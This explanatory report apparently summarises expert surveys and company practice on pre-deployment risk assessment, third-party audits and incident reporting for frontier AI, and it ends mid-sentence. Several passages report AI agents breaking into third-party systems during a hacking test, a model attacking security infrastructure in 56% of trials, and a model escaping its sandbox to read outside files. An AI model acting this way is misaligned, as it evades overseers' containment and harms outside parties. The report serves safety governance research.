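# Which AI risk mitigations experts consider most effective: pre-deployment assessment, third-party audits and incident reporting

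## What are the three measures, and what would it mean for them to work?

Pre-deployment risk assessment, third-party audits and incident reporting are three ways to reduce the risks from the most capable AI models. In a pre-deployment risk assessment, a company checks an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities and studies how people could misuse it and how it could fail. In a third-party audit, people from outside the company examine the model or the company's safety practices. Incident reporting means informing a regulator, other companies or the public of a harm, a security breach or a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not). When researchers ask AI risk experts to rate a long list of possible measures, these three rank at or near the top.

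The models in question are general-purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and computer code, interpret images and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision. A model gains these abilities through training, in which software adjusts a vast number of internal values, called weights, until the model captures patterns in very large quantities of data. Programmers do not write the abilities in by hand, so even the developer has no complete list of them when training ends. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and few companies do it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic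 and Google DeepMind, and the Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Bengio and colleagues sort the possible harms into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons), malfunctions (misleading advice, flawed code and, at the extreme, a system that escapes human control) and systemic risks (the effects of widespread use on employment, for example). The EU's AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely through society. An AI-assisted biological attack is a systemic risk under the Act but malicious use in Bengio and colleagues' scheme. The EU's sense matters more here because one of the two main expert surveys, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), is based on it. The survey covered disruption of critical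 sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and other serious threats to public health and safety, and harmful bias.

### Pre-deployment risk assessment

Uuk and colleagues told respondents that a pre-deployment assessment would cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, draw on specialists in the relevant fields and inform the decision on whether to deploy the model. It would also include dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm.

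Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives an example of pre-deployment assessment. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests, on several versions of the model from different points in training. For chemical and biological weapons, they compared the model with two thresholds from the company's published safety policy. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known kind of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing a new kind of weapon.

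Testers did much of this work on a version of the model without its safeguards, because refusals would make its capabilities hard to measure. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence worked through attack scenarios with the model and scored how much it added, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (insight that few experts anywhere could provide). The biologists gave it a median score of 2. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two automated tasks about acquiring a dangerous virus, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Anthropic judged, with some stated uncertainty, that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one.

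That judgement shaped the release. Anthropic gave the general public Fable 5.1, which has automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges about biology and cybersecurity as they happen. It gave Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, only to individuals and organisations it had vetted. It published the written results in a system card of more than 200 pages, released alongside the model.

An assessment can also delay a model's development or release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the Astra model found unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks. Astra became the first model OpenAI classed as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the company delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In both cases, though, the company set the thresholds, ran or commissioned most of the tests, and made the decision.

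### Third-party audits of models and of companies

Outside examiners are meant to supply the independence that such an arrangement lacks. People use the terms for this work differently, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them most carefully. It uses *evaluate* to mean measuring some property of a model, a system or an organisation, and *verify* to mean confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. "Assessment" covers either activity or both. An audit is an assessment by outsiders who do both, compare what they find with a relevant standard, and have deep and secure access to non-public information. By that definition, much of what people call auditing is only outside testing.

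The same Anthropic release is also an example of outside testing. Before launch, the company gave external evaluators a version of the model trained against harmful behaviour, a version without that training, or both. One evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that studies how far AI can work autonomously. Its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model was well short of replacing the company's researchers. The evaluators reported to Anthropic, which used their results in rating the risks and deciding on the launch, and described them publicly in the system card.

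An audit can examine the company as well as its model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes three levels of audit, which also apply to external auditors although the paper is about internal ones. A model-level audit examines the model itself. A system-level audit examines the processes around it, such as protecting the weights from theft, monitoring use and responding to incidents. A governance-level audit checks whether the board really oversees dangerous capabilities, who has the right to approve a release, and whether the company's public statements are accurate. A company can pass at one level and fail at another, for example by monitoring its users well but releasing a model it should have held back.

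Brundage and colleagues favour the wider kind of audit because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, for example if someone steals it or staff rely on it internally. Their auditors would interview employees and read governance records as well as test the model. The board, the executives and in some cases a regulator would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. They also propose four assurance levels, based on how much the auditor had to take on trust. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues do not think this is feasible yet. Some outside work has already moved from assessing models to assessing companies. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR published an estimate that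 AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

Uuk and colleagues asked experts to rate a measure in which a government or an independent body audits a model before deployment. The auditors would have enough technical access to fine-tune the model and test what it could then do. High ratings for this measure do not extend to audits of governance.

### Incident reports

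Assessments and most audits look for problems in advance, while incident reporting starts after something has gone wrong or nearly has. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines incident reporting as the formal processes by which organisations document and share safety incidents, security breaches, near misses and intelligence about threats.

OpenAI had such an incident in 2026. AI agents working on a test of hacking ability broke into a third party's computer systems, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, isolated its training systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. It also used the incident to build a new test, which gives a model very hard hacking tasks and leaves the surrounding security infrastructure as bait, to see whether the model attacks that instead.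 An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the infrastructure in 56% of trials without its usual safeguards, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI described all this publicly, so other developers could in principle copy the test. Developers can also publish less serious incidents. During outside testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity and reported it in the system card.

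Both companies chose to tell the public. Companies can also report to a regulator, as European and Californian law now require for some serious incidents. These reports can stay confidential, so they can include details that would help an attacker or a competitor, and the regulator can ask questions and compare reports across companies. Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, are open to every researcher, but they depend mostly on news stories and submissions from outsiders, so they seldom capture near misses inside a laboratory. Uuk and colleagues mainly had reports to regulators in mind, since they describe disclosure to appropriate parties "such as select governments". They also combine reporting safety incidents with sharing cybersecurity intelligence in one measure, so a respondent who valued only one of the two could not show it.

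### Detection, response and outcome

Saeri and colleagues use a definition of mitigation from the risk-analysis literature: an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. The three measures produce information, such as test results and reports, so they reduce risk only indirectly. For a measure to work, it must detect a problem, someone must act on the finding, and that action must reduce harm.

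Suppose, purely for illustration, that an audit finds 60% of the serious faults in a model, that the company heeds half of the findings, and that its fixes work 80% of the time. If every fault would do equal harm, the share of harm prevented is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 24%.

If auditors find 60 out of 100 faults, and the company acts on 30 of those and eliminates 24, about three quarters of the harm remains, even though each step succeeds at least half the time. Finding every fault would raise the share eliminated to only 40%, because the company would still ignore half of them. Raising the company's response rate from 50% to 90%, with no change in detection, would raise it to 43%.

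Faults differ in severity, so 24% is too high if the audit misses mainly the worst ones, and too low if the company acts first on the most serious findings. If the company's own testers would have caught and fixed 8 of those 24 faults anyway, the audit prevented only 16. However, Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies which expect an outside review may invest in safety earlier, a benefit that would never show up as a finding. The effects of different measures also can't simply be added together. Two measures that each prevent 24% of the harm prevent 48% together if they catch entirely different faults, about 42% if their successes are independent, and only 24% if they catch the same ones. Incident reporting has a further limit, since a report can prevent only later events when the first one does harm.

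Real cases tend to stall at particular links. In September Anthropic gave two reasons for concluding that its model had not crossed a threshold for automated research. One was that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. METR's estimate of 1.9, possibly as high as 3, is close to that line. Anthropic decided that the next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold either, and Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews such documents at length, objected. Whoever is right, an outside measurement did not by itself settle what the company should do. The Astra result bears on the last link. The drop from 56% to none is a large change in behaviour under test conditions and is evidence that the response had an effect, but it does not show how many real break-ins the response has prevented.

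### Should, would and has

People who discuss these measures often confuse three questions: whether companies *should* adopt a measure, whether it *would* reduce risk, and whether it *has* reduced risk. A person may think companies should adopt a measure because it is cheap, or because the public has a right to know, while doubting that it prevents much harm. Whether it would reduce risk is a prediction that depends on the conditions one imagines. Only experiment or observation can show whether it has. An expert survey that Jonas Schuett led in 2023 asked the "should" question. Uuk and colleagues asked the "would" question, and told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Those assumptions exclude many of the ways in which the links in the chain break.

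*Perceived effectiveness* is expert belief that a measure would reduce risk. *Demonstrated effectiveness* is the extent to which experiments or observation have shown that it reduces harm. A measure's popularity among people who write frameworks is weaker evidence that it works than either of these. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its database *AI Risk Mitigations*, which contains 2,206 measures from 47 frameworks, covers what the literature proposes, not what organisations use or how effective the measures are.

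Three terms from survey research will recur. A Likert scale is a set of ordered answers, usually five, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If 80% of respondents agree that audits would reduce a risk, we learn how many hold that belief but not how large the reduction would be. A purposive sample consists of people the researchers chose for their expertise rather than at random, so its percentages describe the respondents and may not apply to experts in general. A Delphi study questions experts in several anonymous rounds and shows them each other's answers and reasons between rounds so they can revise their own. Opinions often converge, which may be because the better arguments persuaded people or only because the minority gave way.

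## Do experts agree that companies should adopt these measures?

The earliest clear evidence of agreement comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that surveyed 51 experts in the spring of 2023. Almost all of them thought that AI companies should assess powerful models before release, commission outside audits and report safety incidents (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*).

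### Who answered, and what they rated

The survey's statements were about "AGI labs", meaning companies that say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have this stated goal, and Schuett and colleagues added Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research.

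The researchers built a purposive sample by choosing sectors, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally adding some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise mainly by publications and positions. They invited 92 people, and 51 (55.4%) replied between 26 April and 8 May. About half the respondents (25) worked at AI companies, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or nonprofits, though people could name more than one sector. The answers were anonymous, but 33 respondents agreed to be listed publicly. Eleven of those worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI.

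Each of the 50 statements said that companies should take a specific measure. Schuett and colleagues took them from existing and planned company practices, proposals in the literature and conversations with experts. Respondents had to answer 30 of the statements, and the other 20 were optional. They used a five-point Likert scale, which the researchers converted to numbers from -2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), leaving "I don't know" out of the averages. Respondents gave about 45 answers each, and the median respondent finished in 11 minutes. That is roughly 15 seconds per statement, so the scores reflect quick reactions to general principles.

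### Nearly everyone agreed with nearly everything

Across the 50 statements, an average of 85.2% of respondents agreed and 4.6% disagreed. The mean score was 1.39, and a majority agreed with every statement but one. Because agreement was so widespread, comparing the practices with one another is more useful than considering a high score by itself.

| Companies should... | Strongly agree | Agree in total | Mean score | Respondents |
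|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 92.2% | 98.0% | 1.90 | 51 |
| Evaluate dangerous capabilities | 86.3% | 98.0% | 1.88 | 51 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 84.3% | 98.0% | 1.80 | 51 |
| Report safety incidents | 76.5% | 96.1% | 1.72 | 51 |
| Pause development if a model proves dangerous enough | 74.5% | 92.2% | 1.61 | 51 |
| Commission third-party governance audits | 45.9% | 86.5% | 1.34 | 37 |
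| Treat internal deployments like external ones | 27.8% | 77.8% | 0.97 | 36 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 25.5% | 72.5% | 0.90 | 51 |
| Notify other AI companies before deployment | 10.5% | 42.1% | 0.44 | 38 |

Pre-deployment risk assessment came first. Of the 51 respondents, 47 strongly agreed, three somewhat agreed and one was neutral, which gives

(47 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 51 = 1.90.

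That is close to the maximum of 2. Incident reporting came tenth, with 39 people strongly agreeing, ten somewhat agreeing, one strongly disagreeing and one answering that they did not know. If the one person who disagreed had strongly agreed instead, the mean would have risen from 1.72 to 1.80, level with model audits. The differences are so small that the order within the top ten means very little.

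Other measures in that group scored close to these three, so a reader in 2023 could have chosen a different shortlist from the same data with almost equal justification. Restrictions on who may use a powerful model, and how, scored 1.80. External red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, scored 1.76. Close monitoring of released systems and the use of the best available safety techniques both scored 1.75, a response plan for security incidents scored 1.74, and continued testing for dangerous capabilities after release scored 1.73.

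The survey had separate statements for two practices that Uuk and colleagues later combined in a single measure. Reporting accidents and near misses scored 1.72, while sharing threat intelligence and information about security incidents within the industry scored 1.49. This suggests that experts favour the first more strongly, although fewer people answered the second statement, which was optional.

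### Where agreement weakened

Third-party audits of a company's governance scored 1.34, well below the 1.80 for audits of its models. Schuett and colleagues suggest that respondents may have known less about governance audits. Only two of the 37 who answered chose "I don't know", but unfamiliarity could also help explain why 15 chose "somewhat agree". Whatever the reason, the near-unanimous support for model audits does not fully extend to the wider audits that Brundage and colleagues favour.

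Support was weaker still for telling others about a powerful model before deploying it. Notifying an appropriate state actor scored 0.90, and notifying other AI companies scored 0.44. The latter was the only one of the 50 statements without majority support: 16 of 38 respondents agreed, 11 were neutral, five disagreed and six did not know. Yet almost all respondents agreed that companies should report incidents to both state actors and other AI companies. Schuett and colleagues thought that some respondents may have doubted whether notifying competitors in advance was feasible, rather than whether it was desirable.

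Pre-deployment assessment also received less support when a statement applied it to anything other than a new model's first public release. Only 10 of 36 respondents strongly agreed that companies should treat internal deployments, such as using a model to write their own code, like external ones, and in particular assess the risks first. Asked whether companies should repeat the assessment after a significant update to a released model, 23 of 51 strongly agreed and seven disagreed, for a mean of 1.14.

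### Did company staff agree more than outsiders?

Schuett and colleagues found that respondents from AI companies agreed with the proposed practices more strongly than those from civil society or academia. Across all statements, company respondents had a mean score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers took this as a sign that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly.

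That conclusion looks fragile. The test treated every rating as a separate observation, although each person supplied dozens, and this makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is. The paper's table of sector scores for each statement also does not reproduce the gap. Averaged over the 50 statements, the scores are about 1.42 for company staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society. It is safer to conclude that all three groups were strongly in favour than that company staff were the most supportive.

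On the three measures themselves, the sectors hardly differed:

| Companies should... | Company staff | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.96 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Report safety incidents | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Pause development if a model proves dangerous enough | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

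The researchers found no significant difference between sectors on any single statement, but they acknowledge that with groups this small they could easily have missed a real disagreement. The last two rows of the table may show examples. Company staff supported finding out whether a model is dangerous as strongly as anyone, but they were less supportive of stopping work if it is, and of telling a government before release. These gaps are only suggestive, but both concern acting on the result of an assessment.

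### Agreement is not an estimate of effect

Schuett and colleagues asked only what companies should do, so their scores can't be converted into estimates of how much risk each practice would remove. Suppose a respondent thinks audits would prevent a third of serious harms and incident reporting a twentieth, but considers both well worth doing. That person would choose "strongly agree" for both. More than three quarters of respondents chose that answer, the highest on the scale, for each of the three measures, so the survey could not record any differences in the benefit those respondents expected.

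The researchers did not ask for reasons either. They deliberately kept the statements general and did not specify who would carry out an audit, what access the auditor would have, or when the practice should begin.

### What companies have taken up since

In 2023 companies had adopted these practices unevenly. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test it for risky behaviour such as long-term planning. OpenAI had also announced plans for third-party model audits, but Schuett and colleagues found no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They also found no public information on how far any of the companies reported safety incidents.

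In September 2023, companies began publishing protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks from their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish such protocols. Four more joined later, but METR counted only twelve companies that had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the French company Mistral among the signatories that had not.

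For actual practice, the best overview is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, relied on public documents and on a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. It could therefore have missed practices that a company keeps private. It found that:

- Five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published dangerous capability evaluations of their flagship models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had not.
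- Four of those five, all except xAI, had described safety testing by outsiders before release. Z.ai confirmed that it had commissioned none.
- None of the nine had documented an independent review of its own safety evaluations for the flagship model.

Such reviews do sometimes happen, despite the third finding. The index looked at Claude Opus 4.7 for Anthropic, but in March 2026 METR published a review of the company's report on sabotage risks from an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Still, outside testing is much more common than outside checking of a company's own results, which is closer to what Brundage and colleagues mean by an audit. The testers' independence also varies. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators, though it says payment never depends on their conclusions, and it has the final say over what its published reports include about their findings.

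Seven experts graded the companies for the index. Two of the experts, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, had also answered the 2023 survey. No company received higher than a C+ for risk assessment.

Company practice also varies on the points where the 2023 consensus was weaker. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the model was in broad use inside the company, whereas Meta said that the tests of its model came before broad internal use. Incident reporting is harder to track because reports to regulators can be confidential. The institute found no public commitment by Mistral to notify governments of serious incidents. Chinese law requires Alibaba to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, but that duty does not specifically cover catastrophic failures.

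Companies have moved away from what most respondents wanted on pausing. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced such binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

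## Why do experts rate these measures highly?

Experts favour these measures mainly because they do not trust AI companies to judge their own models and prefer safety claims that outsiders can check. These reasons appear in the written comments that Uuk and colleagues collected for their 2024 survey, from the 76 experts who rated the measures and from a pilot workshop. The comments are better evidence of which arguments experts make than of how many experts hold each one. The researchers also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help summarise the comments, and a summary can merge distinct objections. Several respondents explain their reasoning at length in their own papers, where it is easier to test.

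### Incident reporting

Respondents who supported incident reporting pointed to aviation. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, the airline regulator. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025), who both answered the 2024 survey, explain that people use the system because the reports do not identify them and, with some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

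The argument for doing something similar with AI is that each company sees only its own failures. If four companies each notice a model tampering with its monitoring once, none may consider it important, but someone who receives all four reports can see a pattern and warn everyone else. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), one of the papers behind the survey's incident-reporting measure, adds that developers who hear about other companies' risks and remedies can design better safety practices.

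Respondents also valued reports of near misses, which are far more common than accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern, but if they do, a regulator that collected only cases of major harm would miss more than 99% of them. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI.

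Developers can learn more from a near miss if it has the same cause as a possible disaster. If a model escapes its sandbox and reads a few files, a more dangerous model could escape the same way. Deliberate misuse is harder to learn from in this way, because someone who asks a model for help with a weapon and then gives up may leave nothing that the developer would recognise as a near miss.

The main objection is information overload, which the hospital figures also illustrate. On those figures, a system that accepts near misses as well as harmful events receives more than five times as many reports as one that accepts only harmful events, and over a hundred times as many as one limited to major harm. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that broad criteria can bury real threats under low-priority reports. They would start by requiring reports only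 of narrowly defined, severe events and let people report the rest voluntarily. AI may make the problem worse. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that AI agents file incident reports themselves, and therefore also calls for ways to filter out floods of spurious reports.

The threshold has to be clear, wherever it is set. Wei and Heim describe what happened when American rules did not specify exactly which documents about safety defects car makers had to hand over. The companies denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled its cars for the faults it had disputed.

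Protection from punishment is a harder condition to meet. Companies that expect a fine will report less, so a system for learning from mistakes has to be lenient, which conflicts with holding companies responsible. Wei and Heim found that few real systems try to do both. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that aviation separates the airlines, the regulators and the accident investigators, and that without this separation operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases have no such investigators. The argument that incident reporting worked in aviation therefore supports much more than a duty to file reports, and it is disputed whether the rest would transfer to AI.

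### Third-party audits

Respondents wanted audits mainly because auditors are independent and bring a fresh view. Independence matters because a company that wants to release a model on schedule has a reason to find it safe. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early. A fresh view would help even an honest company, because people in close-knit teams tend to suppress their own doubts and explain away warnings. Outsiders may also know things that the team does not, and an auditor who has worked with several companies may recognise a problem they have seen elsewhere.

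A review can have either benefit without the other. A second team inside the company offers a fresh view but little independence, while an outside firm that reruns the company's tests may be independent but will probably miss the same problems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own tests and criteria. Their paper makes the fullest case for audits, but it is not separate confirmation of the survey, because two of its authors helped write the survey and five answered it.

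Audits also depend on access. With "black-box" access, an auditor can send a model questions and see its answers but cannot look inside it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much, because the answers are direct evidence of how the system behaves. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that it is not enough. Three of that paper's authors, including Casper, answered the survey. If a model refuses dangerous requests, an auditor who can only question it learns about the refusals, but not what a thief could do with the model after training them away. The audit that Uuk and colleagues described avoids this by letting the auditor fine-tune the model.

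The objections in the comments were that standards are missing, expertise is scarce and audits can be biased or flawed. Without an agreed standard, an auditor can describe a model's behaviour but has no firm basis for passing or failing it. Brundage and colleagues accept this and say that audits need meaningful standards that companies have strong incentives to meet. They also recognise the shortage of auditors, but to protect auditors' independence they want people to wait before moving between AI companies and auditing firms. Many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models work at the companies that build them, so this rule would worsen the shortage, at least for a few years.

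A flawed audit can do more harm than no audit, because the company can cite it to reassure people. Even a good audit goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw the finding when those conditions change.

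### Pre-deployment assessment

Assessing a model before release is appealing because the company can still fix it, restrict it or hold it back. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

Respondents worried about company bias, box-ticking and false negatives, which are test results that make a dangerous model look safe. A test may find no dangerous ability only because the testers did not try hard enough or asked the wrong questions.

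Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains an example of how little a reassuring result can prove. Before releasing its Beam model, the developer tested whether an early version helped novices more than Kimi K3, another AI model, in planning how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. The trial was small, covered one pathogen and produced a significant outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But a small sample and an outlier are reasons to doubt any conclusion, including that one. Suppose that a model would enable one novice in ten to produce a workable plan. The chance that a trial with ten novices would see no successes at all is

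0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, or 35%.

Reflection did treat the trial as only one piece of evidence, and it has begun trials in real laboratories for more capable models.

Tests can also exaggerate a model's ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that this happens when the model has seen similar questions in its training data. A company that wants to release a model could use this uncertainty to dismiss a worrying score while accepting a reassuring one without question. Even without such bias, a company can meet a legal duty to carry out an assessment by producing a document that nobody uses when deciding whether to release the model.

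Most of these objections are compatible with a high rating, because experts in the survey rated the measures assuming good implementation and competent supervision. Someone could rate assessments as very effective and still comment that companies would do them badly. False negatives are the exception, because even a careful and honest assessor can miss a danger.

### Do the shared reasons hold up?

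Distrust of self-assessment is a good argument for audits, but it does not explain why experts also rate the other two measures highly. Companies carry out most pre-deployment assessments themselves, and a regulator usually learns of an incident inside a laboratory only if the company reports it. Companies' own work is also valuable because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, developers have complete documentation of their systems and the access they need to diagnose problems. It is more defensible to argue that companies should do the testing and someone else should be able to check it. The checker need not be a government acting alone. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a separate survey of 166 experts, respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should be the only ones to set danger thresholds.

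The argument for preferring measures that outsiders can check is about incentives. If nobody can verify a safety claim, a careless company can make the same claim as a careful one while spending less on safety. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that once outside experts can verify such claims, less cautious companies have a reason to invest more in safety. This is plausible, but a measure can be easy to check without reducing much risk. Outsiders can confirm that a company ran a test and got a particular score, but it is much harder for them to verify a good safety culture, which may matter more. Checking can also make scores misleading, because developers may train a model to do well on a known test without making it any safer.

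Respondents also believed that concrete risks, such as weapons, are easier to test for than slow harms to democracy. For a biological weapon, testers can list the steps in making a known pathogen, ask specialists which are hardest and see whether the model helps with them. They have no comparable list for a gradual loss of trust in elections, to which millions of individually harmless outputs might contribute. Incident reporting has the same difficulty. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers may be unable to detect diffuse harms and may have to rely on reports from the people affected.

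But a test that is easy to specify may still be hard to interpret. Researchers can't ethically let someone attempt a biological attack to test whether a model enables it, so they use substitutes such as written questions, simulations and harmless laboratory tasks. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, describes an important gap between what models know on benchmarks and what people can do with them in a real laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that in one benchmark, models' refusal rates poorly predicted how risky the protein sequences they generated were. The experts' belief is therefore only partly right, because weapons tests produce more definite numbers than anything available for risks to democracy, but those numbers still leave a lot of uncertainty about real attacks.

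### Why customer screening and unlearning did worse

Experts gave lower ratings to measures such as customer screening (checking who customers are before giving them access to a powerful model) and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model). This may seem odd, since both act on a danger directly, while assessments, audits and reports only produce information.

Experts probably rate these measures highly partly because they apply to many kinds of risk. The survey covered four very different areas of risk, and an audit can look for problems in any of them. Some other measures are narrower. For example, checking customers' identities doesn't stop a model from discriminating against job applicants, and removing a model's knowledge of virology doesn't protect elections.

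There are also doubts about whether either measure works. An attacker can use someone else's account, or an open-weight model that needs no account. Knowledge that helps to make a weapon may also help to make a vaccine, so removing it can make a model less useful, and it is hard to show that the knowledge is gone. Researchers have evaluated unlearning with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model that fails those questions may still contain knowledge that different questions or further training would bring out.

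These doubts differ from most objections to audits and assessments, which concern whether people would do them properly. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume good implementation, which set aside many objections to the top three measures but few objections to unlearning. That may have widened the gap between their ratings.

### Why respondents wanted a combination

Respondents wanted a combination of measures because each can catch problems that the others miss. An assessment tests for dangers that the company has thought of, an audit can expose mistakes in the assessment, and incident reports reveal failures that appear only in real use. Gailmard and colleagues describe incident reporting as a feedback loop, in which the reports improve the tests for the next model. Wei and Heim give a more pessimistic reason based on normal accident theory, which holds that serious failures are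 inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. If that applies to AI, developers will still need to learn from incidents after release, however much they test beforehand.

The survey's format also encouraged this preference. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to pick a top ten, so even someone who strongly favored one measure had a reason to choose others. Measures that share a weakness add little to one another. A company that misleads its auditor about a model's training may also mislead the regulator about incidents. An assessment and an audit that use the same benchmark will share its errors.

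A portfolio of only the three measures experts favour would have another weakness, because acting on their findings requires other measures. Anthropic, for example, followed its assessment of Mythos 5.1 with customer screening. A highly rated measure may therefore depend on one that is rated low by itself.

Combining measures also costs more, and the same few specialists may have to run the assessments, audit them and investigate the incidents. It is hard to judge from the comments whether this is practical, since only 24 of the 76 respondents wrote about feasibility.

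## Do other expert studies point the same way?

Other experts also want AI companies to test their models and let outsiders check them, but few researchers have asked experts whether these measures would reduce risk more than the alternatives. The clearest ranking comes from a 2022 survey of people involved in AI auditing, whose experience was mostly with older kinds of AI system. The other studies covered the size of the risks, general principles, or safeguards other than pre-deployment assessment, third-party audits and incident reporting.

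### How much would mitigation help?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

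They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do and add no further measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The definition doesn't specify any measures, budget or laws. The researchers kept it short because they worried that a more specific definition, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people to a number whose practical meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

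| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Approximate relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons development, whether or not a person intends the harm. The relative reduction for that risk is

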